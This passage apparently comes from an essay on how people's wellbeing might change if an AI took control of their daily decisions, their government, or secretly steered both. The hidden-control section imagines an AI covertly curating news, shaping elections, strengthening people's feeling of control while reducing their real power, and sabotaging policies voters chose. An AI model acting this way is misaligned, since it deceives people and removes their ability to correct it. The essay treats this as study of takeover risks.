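People who could not leave would lose a protection that monks and volunteers have, which is the ability to reconsider. But, as in the speed limit experiment, people may resent an arrangement less, at least at first, if they have no hope of ending it.

People born under the AI would never have known freedom, so they might be more content than their parents. But their contentment would be weaker evidence that the arrangement was good for them, because they would have nothing to compare it with. They might also be more fragile, as the experiments with cage-raised dogs and infant monkeys suggest. A society of people who had never solved a serious problem might do well for generations, then cope badly if the AI stopped working.

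The effects also depend on what kind of control people lose and whether they know they have lost it, so the predictions differ across three versions of the scenario.

| Version | Who makes daily decisions | Who governs | What people believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed days | AI | AI | That the AI controls both |
| Free days | People | AI | That they control only their own days |
| Hidden control | People, with hidden steering | AI | That they control both |

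### When AI makes every daily decision

Suppose an AI plans a woman's whole day. It decides when she gets up, what she eats, which classes she takes and which friends she sees. Its decisions suit her better than her own would, but she can't overrule them or switch the AI off.

Someone who never agreed to let an AI make her decisions would probably be less satisfied with her life than if she made them herself, and would want control of them back. This prediction merits moderate confidence because it fits the research on former hospital patients, long-serving prisoners and care home residents, and the research on each group has different weaknesses.

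The size of the effect is much less certain. Good moods and overlapping questions probably inflate the correlations between autonomy and wellbeing, and an AI that knew a person's tastes would spare her one of the usual drawbacks of letting others choose. She might also partly get used to losing control, as many people do to becoming disabled. Her daily mood could be nearly normal if the AI kept her busy and in good company. There is little reason to expect severe depression, because patients' symptoms usually changed little when they gained freedom.

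She would probably also become worse at planning and deciding because she never practised, although the evidence for this, such as the survey of women in Spanish prisons, is thin. The AI could prevent some of the loss by making her practise.

If she chose the arrangement and still endorses it, she might suffer little or no harm, as seems to be true of well-educated monks and nuns. But she would have to keep endorsing it for decades, and if the AI could not be switched off, she could not act on a change of mind.

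Some people already live partly this way. In algorithmic management, software assigns tasks to workers, tracks their speed and rates their performance. A courier may get every address, route and deadline from an app. Like the woman, these workers make few decisions, but their situation differs from hers in almost every other way. They may be badly paid and under time pressure, and they can go home or look for another job. If they are unhappy, the cause could be the deadlines or the pay rather than the loss of control.

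The research on job strain and heart disease also doesn't isolate the effect of control. A fair test would randomly assign couriers at one company either to choose their deliveries or to have software choose for them, with the same pay, workload and ratings. If the couriers without a choice did worse after a year, that would be direct evidence about how being managed by AI affects people.

People who let AI assistants make decisions for them usually face little pressure, but they delegate by choice and can stop. They are like a heart patient who gladly leaves her prescriptions to a cardiologist, so their contentment would not show how people feel when they can't take decisions back. Those who delegate most may also have been unusually busy, anxious or trusting to begin with.

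Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning people an AI assistant that either decides for them or only advises them. They would need to measure mood and satisfaction for several months, then withdraw the assistant and see how well people managed alone. Without this last step, they could judge the assistant a success without noticing that people had lost skills. *When Autonomy Breaks* describes far more complete delegation than such a trial could ethically test.

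### When people run their own days but not their society

In the second version, an AI sets the laws, manages the economy and settles disputes between countries. The woman chooses her own home, friends, meals and projects. She knows that no vote, strike or protest could change how the AI governs.

Her mood and life satisfaction would probably change less than in the first version. Most people spend far more of the day on their own affairs than on politics, and the Swiss research provides no robust evidence that extra political power makes people happier. She would also still have a lot of autonomy by the measures psychologists normally use. But confidence in this prediction should be low because no study has compared people who govern themselves with people who are equally free, safe and prosperous but have no say in government.

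The average could also hide large differences between people. Campaigners, judges and local councillors would lose the work that gave them a purpose. People who draw their sense of control from a group might suffer too. Communities with a history of rule by outsiders might see the AI as another foreign government, however well it treated them. The First Nations data, despite their weaknesses, are a reason not to dismiss this possibility.

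This is also the version in which Kulveit and colleagues' argument matters most. The woman would have her free days only as long as the AI allowed them. If its aims changed, or if it misunderstood what people valued, people would be unable to correct it. Her life expectancy and living standards could then fall decades later, even if losing the vote never upset her. The risk depends on how the AI behaves, so evidence about human psychology cannot show how large it is.

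### When people only seem to govern themselves

In the third version, people vote, debate and choose careers as they do now, but an AI secretly steers the results. It decides what news they see and which candidates seem trustworthy, and it arranges meetings that seem accidental but lead to jobs and marriages. The philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold describe a milder possibility, a "well-curated moral zoo" in which AI limits bad behaviour so skilfully that people may not notice the restrictions.

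If people never found out that an AI was managing them, they would probably feel about as autonomous and satisfied as if they governed themselves. Confidence in this is moderate for minor choices over short periods, because people who faced undisclosed defaults generally felt as free as others. Confidence is low when the claim is extended to a person's whole life. Mitelut and colleagues suggest that an AI might learn to strengthen people's feeling of control while reducing their real power, since people who felt in charge would have less reason to resist.

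Sparrow's psychological argument would not apply to these people, because they would not know that they had a master to please. Under Pettit's test, people are free from domination if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, which assumes that they usually know whether they are dominated. People who did not know they had a master would pass the test and still be dominated. Anyone who thinks these people have lost something important must therefore rely on an account of welfare or freedom that goes beyond how people feel.

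Mitelut and colleagues also ask whether people would still have agency if an AI could predict their choices. They suggest that predicting future actions with more than 30% accuracy might be enough to raise the question. But predicting a choice is different from controlling it. A friend who knows that someone always orders coffee has not taken away the choice of tea, but an AI that made tea unavailable, or made the person dislike it, would have.

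Even undiscovered control could make people unhappy if the AI governed badly or pursued aims they did not share. For example, voters might repeatedly elect governments that promised to shorten the working week, and the AI might secretly make each attempt fail. Prisoners and patients can blame the institution, but these voters could not blame the AI, so they might conclude that their leaders were corrupt or that people like them were incapable of running a country. The revised theory of learned helplessness predicts that the second belief would be especially discouraging, because they would be attributing the failures to a lasting fault in themselves.
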